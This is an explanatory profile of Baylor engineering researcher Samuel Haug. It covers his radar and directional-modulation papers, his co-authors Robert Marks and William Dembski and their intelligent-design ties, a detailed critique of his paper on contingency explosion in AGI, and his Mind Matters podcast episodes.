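# Samuel Haug: engineering research at Baylor, work with Robert J. Marks and William Dembski, and Mind Matters

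## Who is Samuel Haug, and what do public sources say about his path at Baylor?

Samuel Haug is an engineering researcher who studied at Baylor University, a private Baptist university in Waco, Texas. Most of his published work is about radar and radio transmitters. People outside that field are more likely to come across his name in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In *Exponential Contingency Explosion* (2022), Haug, the engineer Robert J. Marks II and the mathematician William Dembski argued that the situations a complex AI system may meet can multiply faster than anyone can test them. Marks and Dembski are both prominent advocates of intelligent design, and Marks hosted Haug on the Mind Matters podcast in autumn 2021.

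Haug is much less of a public figure than Marks or Dembski. Nearly everything known about his career comes from bylines, one short author note and a podcast's description of its guest. The last two seem to conflict if their dates are ignored, since the author note describes him as bound for medical school and the podcast describes him as an engineering PhD student.

### From a gap year to a doctoral program

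The earliest firm date is 11 June 2020, when an IEEE journal on systems engineering received the manuscript of the AGI paper. (The IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the main professional body in the field.) The first page lists Haug under Baylor's Honors College and Marks under the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. Haug is the corresponding author, who handles correspondence about the paper with the journal and its readers. The three authors revised the text in November 2020, the journal accepted it on 20 January 2021, and it went online on 4 March 2021. People cite it as a 2022 paper because it appeared in the May 2022 issue.

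According to a two-sentence note at the end of the article, Haug had a B.A. from Baylor and was "currently taking a gap year before attending medical school", during which he was doing research with Baylor's engineers. The note doesn't include the subject or year of his degree. The Honors College serves undergraduates, so Haug was probably still a student, or had only just graduated, when the authors submitted the paper with that affiliation. He probably supplied the note later, after graduating.

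By autumn 2021, Mind Matters was introducing Haug as a member of Marks's research group and a PhD student in computer and electrical engineering. The introduction appeared with a podcast episode about AI failures that he recorded with Marks and Justin Bui, another member of the group. In a companion episode, Haug and Bui discussed contingencies and AGI, the subject of the 2022 paper, so the podcast guest and the paper's first author are almost certainly the same man.

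It is unclear why he turned from medicine to engineering, since neither the author note nor the Mind Matters page includes a reason. The obvious guess is that a year of research with Baylor's engineers led to graduate study with them. The two descriptions are compatible because the author note was out of date by the time the issue appeared. IEEE dated the final version of the article, which still mentioned the gap year, 15 April 2022. Four days later, a conference on wireless circuits opened in Waco, and its program included a paper on radar and communications transmitters with "Samuel M. Haug" as first author.

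His publications give the best idea of what he did next. Marks (2025), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists three journal articles and seven conference papers that Haug co-wrote, not counting two duplicate entries. All ten date from 2022 to 2024, and eight deal with radar or radio-frequency circuits. Haug is first author of seven. The list leaves out anything he may have written without Marks.

One of the ten also links the names "Sam Haug" and "Samuel Haug". *Dilated POCS* (Yu, Marks and colleagues, 2022), a preprint about finding a compromise between constraints that cannot all hold at once, lists "Sam Haug" as its last author. The journal version (Yu, Marks and colleagues, 2023) lists the same seven people in the same order, ending with "Samuel Haug".

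It is harder to establish whether Haug finished the doctorate. The radar engineer Charles Baylis co-wrote all eight of the radar and radio papers. His résumé on Baylor University's website, which includes courses up to spring 2023, lists three completed doctoral dissertations, three in progress and a dozen master's theses, none of them by Haug. But Mind Matters placed Haug in Marks's group, so Marks may well have been his supervisor, and Marks's CV has no section for students. A doctorate under Marks could therefore be missing from both documents.

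Haug had papers at the Waco conference in 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the April 2025 meeting, Marks lists five papers by the Baylor group, none of them with Haug. He may have graduated or left by then, but his absence from one meeting is weak evidence, and Marks compiled the list in May 2025, so it doesn't cover the rest of that year. None of these documents gives a dissertation title, a degree date or a later job for Haug. The latest position they document is doctoral student, in 2021.

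### Marks and Baylis

Marks connects the AGI paper, the radar work and the podcast. He was a disc jockey in Terre Haute, Indiana, from 1970 to 1975 and received his PhD in electrical engineering from Texas Tech University in 1977. He taught at the University of Washington from 1978 to 2003 and has been at Baylor since, where he is a Distinguished Professor. He is highly regarded in conventional engineering. He was the first president of the IEEE's Neural Networks Council and edited its journal on neural networks from 1992 to 1997, and the IEEE made him a Fellow for his work in that field. He has also worked on radar. His CV includes a 2015 project for which DARPA, the US military's research agency, sought four senior researchers to consider how radar and communications could share the airwaves.

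The same CV also lists Marks as editor-in-chief since 2015 of *BIO-Complexity*, a journal that publishes work sympathetic to intelligent design, and as director since 2018 of the Walter Bradley Center, which produces Mind Matters. So when Haug met him, Marks was both a professor with a large engineering group and a public advocate.

Baylis has a more conventional profile. He came to Baylor from the University of South Florida in 2008, and he founded the Texas Symposium on Wireless and Microwave Circuits and Systems, the Waco conference where Haug presented. He works on radar transmitters that adjust their own circuits while they run. These are useful because mobile networks and military radar compete for the same frequencies, and a radar that can adapt its signal has a better chance of sharing them.

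The US government has taken a serious interest in this work. In January 2024 Baylor announced SMART Hub (Spectrum Management with Adaptive and Reconfigurable Technology), a research center on spectrum sharing that it runs in partnership with the US Department of Defense. Baylis leads the center and has testified to the US Senate about the future of the country's spectrum, according to *Charlie Baylis* (2025) in the university's interview series, Baylor Connections. Haug's radar papers come from this setting, which has no connection with the argument over evolution.

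### Dembski and intelligent design

William Dembski has doctorates in mathematics (University of Chicago) and philosophy (University of Illinois at Chicago), and a divinity degree from Princeton Theological Seminary. He is the best-known theorist of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things and the universe better than natural selection or any other undirected process. His main book on the subject is *The Design Inference* (Cambridge University Press, 1998). According to his author note in the AGI paper, he now works mostly on educational technology.

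In his central argument, Dembski says that improbability alone isn't evidence of design, because any particular long sequence of coin tosses is improbable. But if the tosses spell out the first hundred prime numbers in binary, the result is very unlikely and also fits a pattern that someone could have written down without seeing the coins. Dembski holds that when both conditions are met and no natural law accounts for the result, design is the right conclusion. He and other advocates apply this test to biological structures. Biologists usually reply that the calculation assumes the wrong process, because natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them, which makes the odds of getting a whole organ at once irrelevant.

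Dembski and Marks extended the argument to computer search. They compare the probability $p$ that a blind search finds its target with the probability $q$ that an assisted search does, and define the "active information" in the assisted search as $\log_2(q/p)$ bits. If blind search succeeds once in a million attempts and assisted search once in a hundred, the active information is about 13.3 bits. This is a fairly uncontroversial way to measure how much a programmer's knowledge helps. More controversially, Marks and Dembski argue that evolution must also have received its information from somewhere, and that an intelligent source is the best candidate. Critics answer that the environment already supplies this information without a designer, because which organisms survive depends on their surroundings.

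Mainstream science rejects intelligent design. The US National Academy of Sciences holds that it is not science, because scientific methods cannot test its claims. In 2005 a federal court in Pennsylvania reached the same view in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* and ruled that a public school district could not require its teachers to present intelligent design as an alternative to evolution.

The subject has caused trouble at Baylor. The university opened a research center with Dembski as director in 1999, faculty members objected, and the administration removed him from the post in October 2000. In 2007 the university shut down the website of Marks's Evolutionary Informatics Lab, which worked on the same questions, and Marks moved the site to a private server. The lab's name remained in use and appears as Dembski's affiliation in the paper with Haug.

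Haug does not necessarily share his co-authors' opinions, since a student can write a paper with a professor without supporting the professor's other causes. The AGI paper cites Dembski and Marks on search and information, but its subject is engineered systems, and it contains no argument about the origin of life. None of the ten titles that Marks lists with Haug's name concerns evolution. Neither the paper nor the Mind Matters page shows where Haug stands on evolution or the origin of life.

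### The Discovery Institute, its center and Mind Matters

The Discovery Institute is a think tank in Seattle and the main organization behind intelligent design in the United States. In 2018 it launched the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, with Marks as director. The center is named after Walter Bradley, an engineer who taught at Texas A&M University and later at Baylor, and co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), which intelligent design advocates count among their founding texts. Marks and Dembski wrote a biography of him together.

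Sources differ on whether the center belongs to Baylor or the Discovery Institute. The AGI paper's funding acknowledgment places it in Seattle, but the paper's author note on Marks places it at Baylor, and Marks's CV lists the directorship under his Baylor employment. On Mind Matters' *Minding the Brain Bingecast* (2025), Marks introduced himself as a Baylor professor and as director of the center "at the Discovery Institute". This spoken description is more reliable because it agrees with the funding acknowledgment and with the center's origin. The Baylor entries most likely reflect where Marks works.

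Mind Matters, also called Mind Matters News, is the center's news site and podcast. It covers artificial intelligence and questions about the human mind, and Marks is one of several hosts. It is openly part of the institute's wider work. The podcast Intelligent Design the Future calls Mind Matters News its "sister podcast" in the show notes to *How Changing Your Mind Can Physically Alter Your Brain* (2026). When Haug appears there, he is therefore speaking on a platform with a declared point of view, in conversation with the professor whose research group he had joined.

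## What did he work on in Baylor's radar and wireless research?

Haug worked mainly on transmitters that send several radio signals in different directions at once, and on keeping those signals accurate at high power. Crowded airwaves create the demand for such transmitters. Many US radars use the S band, which covers 2 to 4 GHz and also suits mobile networks. By 2021, regulators had opened 3.45 to 3.7 GHz to sharing between radar and wireless communications and made 5G the primary user of the lowest 100 MHz, according to *Artificially Intelligent Power Amplifier Array (AIPAA)*, a 2021 conference paper by Baylis, Marks and colleagues.

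A radar in this band may have to change frequency at short notice, and that reduces its range. An amplifier delivers full power only into the right electrical load, or impedance, which depends on the frequency, so a radar that changes frequency without adjusting its circuit transmits less power. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a radar that loses half its power loses about 16% of its range. In slides posted by NTIA, the US agency that manages the federal government's use of the spectrum, Baylis proposes that the radar adjust its circuits within a millisecond of each change.

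### Amplifiers that retune while they run

The group calls its solution the "artificially intelligent power amplifier array". It starts from a phased array, a set of antennas whose signals are timed to combine into a steerable beam. Each antenna has its own amplifier, and an adjustable circuit between the two changes the load on the amplifier. Engineers call this impedance tuning. Fast algorithms would retune all the amplifiers whenever the radar changed frequency or direction.

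Haug was not an author of the 2021 paper, but most of his radar work belongs to this program. As evidence for the idea, Baylis and colleagues reprinted an earlier experiment with a single amplifier. When the transmitter moved from 3.3 to 3.1 GHz, its range dropped and it began to spill energy outside its permitted frequencies. On the group's scale, where anything above zero breaks the limits, the spillover score rose from 0 to almost 2. Retuning improved both, and did so again after a move to 3.5 GHz. The range figures were calculated from measured output power, not measured by tracking real targets.

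A whole array is harder to tune than one amplifier because the settings affect each other and the group's goals of range, energy efficiency and a clean signal conflict. The "artificial intelligence" in the name mostly refers to a plan to use search and learning algorithms on this problem, though the authors called the blind use of AI on optimization problems "a dangerous pitfall".

### Different messages in different directions

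Haug's own research starts with directional modulation. In an ordinary phased array, every antenna sends the same message, and the timing determines where the beam points. With directional modulation, the transmitter picks a separate strength and phase for each antenna and each symbol, so the waves add up to one symbol in one direction and a different symbol in another. A receiver in any other direction picks up a mixture of the symbols, which makes the message hard to read there.

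In Haug, Goad and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Amplifier Nonlinearities on Directionally Modulated Signals in Phased-Array Transmitters*, the antenna settings come from the formula

$$\mathbf{w} = [\mathbf{H}(\theta)^H]^{\dagger}\,\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ holds the symbols wanted in each direction, $\mathbf{H}(\theta)$ holds the phase shifts that each antenna's wave undergoes on the way there, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the strength and phase for each antenna. The superscript $H$ denotes the conjugate transpose, and the dagger the pseudoinverse, a generalized matrix inverse. With sixteen antennas and only three target symbols, many settings would work, and the pseudoinverse gives the one with the least total power.

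The formula assumes that the amplifiers preserve these settings. An amplifier running well below its limit preserves them because it multiplies every input by the same factor. Near its limit, it multiplies strong inputs by a smaller factor than weak ones and can also shift their phase. Directional modulation generally needs a different strength at each antenna, so amplifiers near their limits distort their signals by different amounts, and the waves no longer add up to the right symbols.

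Haug was first author of the paper, which he and his colleagues presented at the Waco conference in April 2022. They simulated a row of sixteen antennas at 3.55 GHz, using a model of a commercial transistor and accounting for how neighboring antennas affect each other. The array sent three symbols at once, at 30, 45 and 60 degrees to one side. Each symbol was one of sixteen possible phases, spaced 22.5 degrees apart, so a receiver would mistake a symbol for its neighbor if the phase was off by more than 11.25 degrees. The team tried two sets of symbols, first with an average input of 0.05 milliwatts per amplifier and then with 100 milliwatts. The table shows how far each phase was from its target.

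| Test | Direction | Intended phase | Error at 0.05 mW | Error at 100 mW | Correct at 100 mW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30° | 45° | 2.1° | 3.9° | Yes |
| 1 | −45° | −90° | 0.6° | 20.3° | No |
| 1 | −60° | 22.5° | 0.2° | 4.4° | Yes |
| 2 | −30° | 135° | 4.2° | 9.9° | Yes |
| 2 | −45° | −45° | 2.8° | 13.4° | No |
| 2 | −60° | 180° | 2.1° | 17.3° | No |

In the simulation, all six symbols arrived correctly at low power, but three of the six were wrong at high power. That 50% error rate may not hold generally, because the team tested only two of the 4,096 combinations that sixteen phases in three directions allow. The simulation does show that amplifier distortion can corrupt a message inside the intended beam, even when the signal's strength carries no information. Earlier research had paid more attention to the stray beams that such distortion sends in unwanted directions.

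### Correcting the distortion

Running the amplifiers at low power reduces distortion, but it also reduces range and usually wastes energy. Haug and colleagues suggested two alternatives. Predistortion alters the input signal so that the amplifier's distortion cancels the alteration. Impedance tuning changes the load, which can make the amplifier behave more linearly or deliver more power.

In January 2023 Haug was first author of a talk at a national radio science meeting on combining impedance tuning with "signal equalization", according to Baylis's résumé on the Baylor University website. Retuning an amplifier for more power also changes its gain and phase, and if each of the sixteen amplifiers changes differently, the directional pattern degrades. Equalization adjusts the inputs to compensate, so that the antennas receive the currents the formula specifies.

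He was also first author of the two main papers that followed. The first, at the IEEE Radar Conference in San Antonio in May 2023, applied directional modulation to an array that handles radar and communications simultaneously while optimizing its circuits. The second was "Real-Time Circuit Optimizations for Dual-Function Radar-Communications", which *IEEE Transactions on Radar Systems* received in July 2023, accepted that December, and included in its 2024 volume.

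All of this depends on knowing the actual current entering each antenna. Haug was third author of a June 2023 paper on this problem. The paper used a software-defined radio (a radio whose functions run largely in software) to measure the current inside the transmitter.

### Predicting when a channel will be free

A radar that shares frequencies also has to predict when other users will transmit. Haug was also first author of a paper on this problem, *Changepoint Detection for Real-Time Spectrum Sharing Radar* (Haug, Egbert and colleagues, 2022). It starts from an existing method that records how long each channel stays busy or idle and uses those durations to predict when the channel will next be free. That method updates its statistics at fixed intervals, so if another transmitter arrives or leaves between updates, the radar keeps relying on outdated data.

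Their version estimates when the last change happened. Each time a busy or idle spell ends, the algorithm recalculates the probability of every possible time since that change, picks the most likely, and bases its predictions only on data from after the change.

The team tested this on one simulated channel, using an error score that gave equal weight to collisions with other users and missed chances to transmit. The benefit came almost entirely when the interference pattern kept changing, where the score fell from 0.264 to 0.094. When the pattern was steady, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.099 and 0.100 in one test and 0.021 and 0.020 in another. The team expected a live system to need further tuning.

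### When requirements conflict

Haug's other published work in this period was more mathematical. A radar signal must meet several requirements, such as limits on its peak power and on the frequencies it occupies. Baylis's group had used alternating projection onto convex sets (POCS) to design such signals since at least 2015. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The method treats each requirement as the set of signals that satisfy it. From any starting signal, it moves to the nearest signal in the first set, then to the nearest in the second, and so on, cycling through the sets repeatedly. If the sets overlap, it settles on a signal that meets every requirement.

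If the requirements conflict, no point satisfies them all, and the method cycles without settling on an answer. "Dilated POCS", which Haug co-wrote, enlarges the sets until they meet. Suppose one requirement allows any number from 0 to 1 and another any number from 3 to 5. If both ranges grow equally, they first touch at 2, when each has grown by 1. The number 2 is the fairest compromise in the sense that it makes the largest violation as small as possible.

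Yu and colleagues let the sets for important requirements grow less than the others, and the set for a requirement that can't be relaxed, such as a law of physics, stays fixed. If the range from 0 to 1 were fixed in the example, the other range would have to grow by 2, and they would meet at 1. The algorithm finds the right amount of growth by repeatedly halving the gap between an amount that is too small, where the projections still cycle, and one that is large enough for them to settle.

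The usual alternative is least squares, which minimizes the total of the squared errors. It can leave one requirement badly violated if that suits the rest. The paper illustrates this with five equations in two unknowns:

$$x_1=0,\quad x_2=0,\quad x_1+x_2=1,\quad x_1+x_2=2,\quad x_1+x_2=7$$

Least squares sets both unknowns to about 1.43, which misses the last equation by 4.14. Dilated POCS sets both to 2, which leaves no equation off by more than 3, but its squared errors total 30, compared with 25.4 for least squares. Dilated POCS is the better choice if one large error would do more harm than several moderate ones.

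The authors also tried the method on simulated CT scans, which a computer reconstructs from X-rays taken at many angles. They added noise to the data and, in one test, sideways movement. Dilated POCS gave cleaner edges and fewer streaks than least squares, but they judged this by eye and gave no numerical score for image quality. They present the method as an alternative and don't claim that it always does better.

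Haug was first author of a follow-up, "Dilated POCS: A Versatile Generalization of Convex Optimization", which the team submitted to *ACM Transactions on Algorithms* in July 2023. It was still under review that December and probably hadn't been published by May 2025, since Marks's CV from that month lists only one POCS paper with Haug's name.

### Sponsors and later work

The US Army paid for much of this research. The same Army Research Office grant funded the 2022 amplifier paper and "Dilated POCS". The grant is probably the $350,000 project on radar and electronic warfare that Baylis lists on his résumé as running from September 2020 to September 2024. Anthony Martone and Benjamin Kirk of the Army Research Laboratory co-authored several of Haug's radar papers. Keysight Technologies, which makes electronic test equipment and design software, donated the simulators for the 2022 paper, and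 Modelithics donated component models.

Keysight also gave the group $120,000 for research on automated amplifier design, starting in August 2023. Haug's paper "Dynamic Faceting in RF Amplifier Design" probably came out of that project, since co-author Casey Latham had worked at Keysight. Haug was first author, and the team submitted the paper in December 2023 to a microwave conference planned for June 2024. It is unclear whether the conference accepted it.

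"Fully Reconfigurable Power Amplifier Array Design", a third paper under review that December, did appear. It was part of the IEEE Radar Conference in Denver in May 2024, and Haug was its first author.

The group has since begun to build the array, but Haug is not an author of the paper on that work. In *Implementation of a Directional Modulation Testbed for Reconfigurable Transmitters*, Swindell, Cox and colleagues (2026) used two antennas to send separate messages at 4.2 GHz to two receivers about four feet away. In a short demonstration, both messages arrived without errors. In a longer test of 80,000 bits per receiver, 6% of the bits were wrong at one receiver and almost 8% at the other. The researchers attributed the errors to the receiving equipment, which sometimes detected a bit that nobody had sent, shifting the rest of the message out of place. With shorter messages, the error rates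 fell to between 2% and 2.4%.

This hardware covers only the directional part of the design. Swindell and colleagues still planned to add impedance tuning, for which they cite Haug's Denver paper and his article in *IEEE Transactions on Radar Systems*.

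## What does his paper with Robert Marks and William Dembski show about complex AI?

Haug wrote "Exponential Contingency Explosion: Implications for Artificial General Intelligence" before his first radar papers. It deals with how the parts of a complex system affect each other, a difficulty that also arises in radar arrays. Its claim that situations multiply faster than anyone can test them rests on simple arithmetic, which is correct apart from one slip. This doesn't show that complex AI must be unreliable or that AGI is impossible, and the authors don't say it does.

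### Counting what a washing machine may meet

Haug and colleagues start with a washing machine that has two sensors. One weighs the load and registers "light" or "heavy". The other shines an LED through the wash water and registers "mild" or "dirty". Two possible readings from each sensor make four combinations, which they call contingencies.

They then list every way a washer could turn out. It either succeeds (1) or fails (0) in each contingency, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible patterns. The authors' "design performance matrix" has a row for each contingency and a column for each pattern. Here are four of the sixteen columns:

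| Load | Water | Always works | Fails on heavy, dirty loads | Works only on light loads | Never works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Mild | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Light | Dirty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Heavy | Mild | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy | Dirty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the sixteen columns has a 1 in every row. A new washer's chance of working isn't necessarily one in sixteen, because, as Haug, Marks and Dembski point out, many different machines can share a column and some columns are more likely than others.

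The surroundings matter too. A washer may behave differently in a cold room or with another detergent, so the authors add environmental variables to the sensor readings. With $|A|$ sensors that have $s$ possible readings each, and $|E|$ environmental variables that have $t$ possible values each, the number of contingencies is

$$|X| = t^{|E|}\,s^{|A|}$$

If testers grade each result on a scale with $|C|$ levels, the number of columns is

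$$|Y| = |C|^{|X|}$$

Adding a room temperature of cold, medium or hot to the two-sensor washer gives 12 contingencies and 4,096 patterns of success and failure. A washer with twenty two-way sensors and no environmental variables has 1,048,576 contingencies and about $6.7 \times 10^{315{,}652}$ patterns. The number of contingencies matters more than the number of patterns, because testers have to check one machine in many situations, not every machine that someone might have built.

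Designers can also leave a variable out. If the missing variable has three possible values, there are three times as many contingencies as they listed, and their tests may miss two-thirds of them.

### The image example

The paper's largest numbers come from image recognition, where Haug, Marks and Dembski treat each pixel as a sensor, so a 100 by 100 image has 10,000 sensors. They multiply 256 brightness levels by three color channels to get 768 values per pixel, and from that calculate $768^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{28{,}854}$, possible images. Haug rounded this to $10^{29{,}000}$ on the podcast, according to the transcript in Mind Matters' *Iron Law of Complexity* (2021).

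This is a mistake. A pixel in standard 8-bit color combines a red, a green and a blue level, so it has $256^3 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible values. The number of possible images is about $10^{72{,}247}$. The mistake makes the paper's case look weaker than it is, but it doesn't affect the argument, because nobody could test either number of images.

A bigger problem is that nearly all of these images look like random static. Haug and colleagues concede this and suggest counting only the images that compress into a small enough file. Even this leaves far too many to test, since a limit of 5 kilobytes would still allow up to about $10^{12{,}041}$ different files. Yet image classifiers often do well on new photographs, because pictures of dogs, for example, have a lot in common. A classifier can therefore work well on the images people actually give it even though the number of possible images is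 huge.

### What the paper takes from the no-free-lunch theorems

The matrix is similar to one that Yu-Chi Ho, Qianchuan Zhao and David Pepyne used in a 2003 article on complexity and security, which resembled a table in the proof of the no-free-lunch theorems. Haug, Marks and Dembski added the analysis of how quickly the matrix grows as a system gains sensors and environments.

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that a search method that does better than average on some problems must do correspondingly worse on others. Suppose there may be a prize behind door A, door B, both or neither. Someone who opens A first finds a prize immediately in two of the four cases, and so does someone who opens B first. Neither order is better unless there is reason to expect prizes behind one door more than the other. A table of this game, with a row for each door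 and a column for each case, has the same form as the washer's matrix.

The common reading of the theorems, that no general method of learning or search can work well, depends on assuming that every conceivable problem has equal weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this assumption "misguided" for the real world, which is full of structure that a learner can exploit. Igel and Toussaint make the objection more formally in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. When problems are equally likely, all methods perform equally well on average only if shuffling the values among the inputs always leaves the set of problems unchanged, and sets of practical problems are unlikely to have this property.

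David Wolpert agrees that the theorems don't recommend equal weights. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he points out that to choose a method, one has to know something about which problems are likely, not just that the weights are unequal.

None of this undermines the count, because Haug and his colleagues use the table without the equal weights. For the same reason, the theorems add no evidence against AGI. They do give a reason for the paper's main remedy, that designers should know their field.

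### Making the problem smaller

Haug, Marks and Dembski use the term "domain expertise" for this knowledge. A washer engineer who knows which detergent gives the worst results can test that one and skip the rest. The lubricant WD-40 got its name because the chemist Norman Larsen succeeded on his fortieth attempt, and they think a high school student would have needed far more. Experts can also rule out results that no design could achieve, such as a road vehicle that is both very safe and very cheap. But ruling out an impossible column of the matrix still leaves every row to consider.

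Their next remedy is to build a prototype, test it, fix what goes wrong and test again. This can reveal variables nobody had thought of, and many faults are easy to correct once seen.

Engineers can also build a system from parts that barely interact. If each sensor's effect is independent of the others, testers can assess the sensors one at a time, and the number of cases falls from $s^{|A|}$ to $s|A|$. For 20 sensors with two states each, that means 40 cases instead of 1,048,576. Haug, Marks and Dembski call such a system disjunctive and a tightly connected one conjunctive, and they expect most real systems to fall in between.

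They illustrate the difference with a car turning right. A conjunctive rule would require the car to turn its wheels, brake lightly on the right and speed up slightly on the left together, while a disjunctive set of rules would let it use any of the three.

Their larger example is Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, which combines separate radar, missile and other subsystems. When a ship enters a new region, its crew can try out the firing rules there while a hardware switch prevents a launch. They praise the system's reliability, but in 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the equipment had worked and the crew had misread its data, an error that loose coupling between machines does little to prevent.

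Splitting up a system has two other limits, and the authors acknowledge both. Someone still has to check how the separate parts behave together. And the environment continues to multiply the count, because every part may have to work in every combination of surroundings:

$$|X| = s|A|\,t^{|E|}$$

With 20 two-state sensors and 20 two-state environmental variables, even a fully disjunctive system has about 42 million contingencies. That number grows linearly only with the number of sensors. The paper's abstract is therefore too optimistic in describing growth as linear for loosely connected systems, because it defines complexity by both sensors and environments.

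This matters a great deal for AGI because people can, by definition, use a general system almost anywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had already made a similar point without the formulas. It expected people to use AGI in an ever wider range of environments, which would make it hard to design valid tests or specify what the system should do.

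### From many situations to untestable AI

The argument is weakest where it moves from a large number of situations to a large risk of failure. Haug and colleagues expect harmful results to become more numerous as the number of contingencies grows. That is plausible, but the number of harmful results is a poor guide to how often a system will fail. A machine that fails in 1% of equally common situations has one bad case if there are 100 situations and 10,000 if there are a million, but its owner sees one failure in every hundred uses either way.

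Counting sensors can also be misleading. If an engineer takes the dirt sensor out of the washer, the remaining sensors have only two possible readings, but people still put in dirty clothes, and the washer can no longer adjust to them. In the paper's terms, dirt has moved from the sensors to the environment, so there are still four contingencies. The sensor made the washer more complicated and better at its job. A system is hard to test mostly because of the variety of conditions it has to handle, whether or not it has a sensor for each.

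In practice, testers sample situations instead of trying to cover them all. A random sample can give a useful guarantee even when the number of possible situations is astronomical, because the guarantee doesn't depend on that number. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent test, the chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so if a system passes 3,000 tests in a row, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than 0.1% of the time.

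Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that don't show up in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing no cases doesn't prove there is no risk. If people use a system a million times a day, a failure rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The guarantee also covers only the conditions the testers sampled from, so a washer that passes 3,000 tests in a warm laboratory may still fail in a cold garage.

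Another approach is to look for failures that depend on combinations of a few factors. In studies between 1999 and 2004, NIST, the US standards agency, found that one or two factors caused most software failures. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, all or nearly all involved no more than six. A program might crash, for example, only when altitude is zero and volume is below a certain level. Testers can find such faults by covering every pair of values, which takes far fewer tests than covering every full combination. For twenty sensors with two possible readings each, eight well-chosen tests include every possible pair of readings. NIST considers testing all combinations of four to six factors "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

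This is the best practical way to handle the paper's million contingencies, at least for ordinary software. It works less well for a neural network that classifies images, because the difference between a wolf and a husky depends on thousands of pixels at once, and no short list of pixel combinations would cover it.

The paper's argument is strongest for rare and unforeseen cases, because sampling can show that a system usually works but can't rule out an uncommon disaster or cover a condition nobody thought to include. Most of the AI failures the paper lists, which include a fatal crash and a false nuclear alarm, are such cases.

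### What follows for AGI

Haug and colleagues expect the complexity of general AI to produce a number of contingencies that is "difficult to address", and they recommend expertise and careful testing. This conclusion is more modest than the title Mind Matters gave the related podcast episode, *Bad News for Artificial General Intelligence*.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible because computer models can't capture the behavior of complex systems such as human beings. The contingency count doesn't support this view. People also meet far more situations than anyone could test them on; a driving examiner, for example, sees a new driver on only a few roads. If an untestable number of situations ruled out general intelligence, it would rule out human intelligence too.

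The paper seems to have had little influence so far. Marks's profile on the website of the IEEE society that publishes the journal, IEEE SMC's *Robert Marks* (2026), lists it among his recent AI publications. It is unclear how often other researchers have cited it, and no published reply is known. That may be because the central claim is hard to dispute. Software testers already knew they couldn't test everything, and the paper doesn't address the methods they had developed in response.

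### AI agents and driverless cars

General-purpose AI has improved enormously since 2022. Models now write software, analyze data and work for hours on tasks that nobody listed in advance, which would be impossible if a useful system needed a separate test for every situation. They do this by applying what they have learned to new cases. In this respect, the paper's worst case, in which the designer knows only the number of sensors and environments, was a poor guide to what developers could build.

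The paper was a better guide to the trouble AI developers would have in checking their work. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their programs for evaluating models. The incidents involved cyber capabilities, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes them as symptoms of a wider problem. Developers can't interpret the inner workings of their most advanced models, so they mostly judge them by their behavior on selected inputs and may find some faults only after release.

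Agents also weaken the standard answers to the contingency problem. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that established methods require the range of behavior to be bounded well enough for a sample to represent it, though they don't require a list of every possible behavior. That range is hard to define for an agent that picks its own tools and sources. If the agent also remembers earlier work, it may behave differently from one week to the next even though nobody has changed the software. Repeated tests may then not be the independent trials of the same system that the rule of three requires.

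Grouping similar cases also becomes risky. In one hypothetical example from Richard and colleagues, an agent proposes to reassign two military units, a maintenance team and a unit protecting the main force. Moving the second unit would expose the main force an hour before its attack. A tester who treated both as ordinary reassignments might check only the harmless one. The researchers mostly inferred these problems from how agents and testing methods work and ran no experiments of their own. They recommend narrower claims about what a system can safely do, limits that the software enforces while it runs, and continued monitoring after deployment.

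Driverless cars have followed much the same course. Haug, Marks and Dembski used them as a test case and noted that some developers had given up on "level 5" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere. Later in 2020 Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering the public rides with no human driver in the Phoenix area, and it has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its cars are level 4, so they drive themselves only in approved areas and conditions. Waymo made the problem manageable largely by restricting the environment, the part of the formula that loose coupling can't control. Unexpected problems still occur, and in May 2025 the company recalled about 1,200 cars because an earlier version of their software could let them drive into chains and gates.

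## What is his connection with Mind Matters, and what did he argue there?

Haug was a guest on the Mind Matters podcast, not a member of staff. His speaker page on Mind Matters lists three episodes, but he recorded only two conversations, both with Marks and Justin Bui. The first, Mind Matters' *When AI Goes Wrong* (2021), is episode 160, which came out on 11 November and runs for 19 minutes. Episode 161, "Bad News for Artificial General Intelligence", followed a week later and runs for 30 minutes. The third listing, Mind Matters' *AI* (2022), is an 81-minute compilation from 30 June that repeats both conversations after an older interview with Bui alone.

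The compilation can give the wrong impression that Haug was discussing LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers believed to be sentient. An announcer opens it with the controversy over the chatbot and introduces Haug and Bui as that week's guests. But Haug's part had come out seven months earlier, and he doesn't mention LaMDA.

There is no sign that Haug wrote for the site, held a fellowship or job at the Walter Bradley Center, or recorded anything for the podcast after 2021. The items tagged with his name are the episodes and the staff's write-ups of them.

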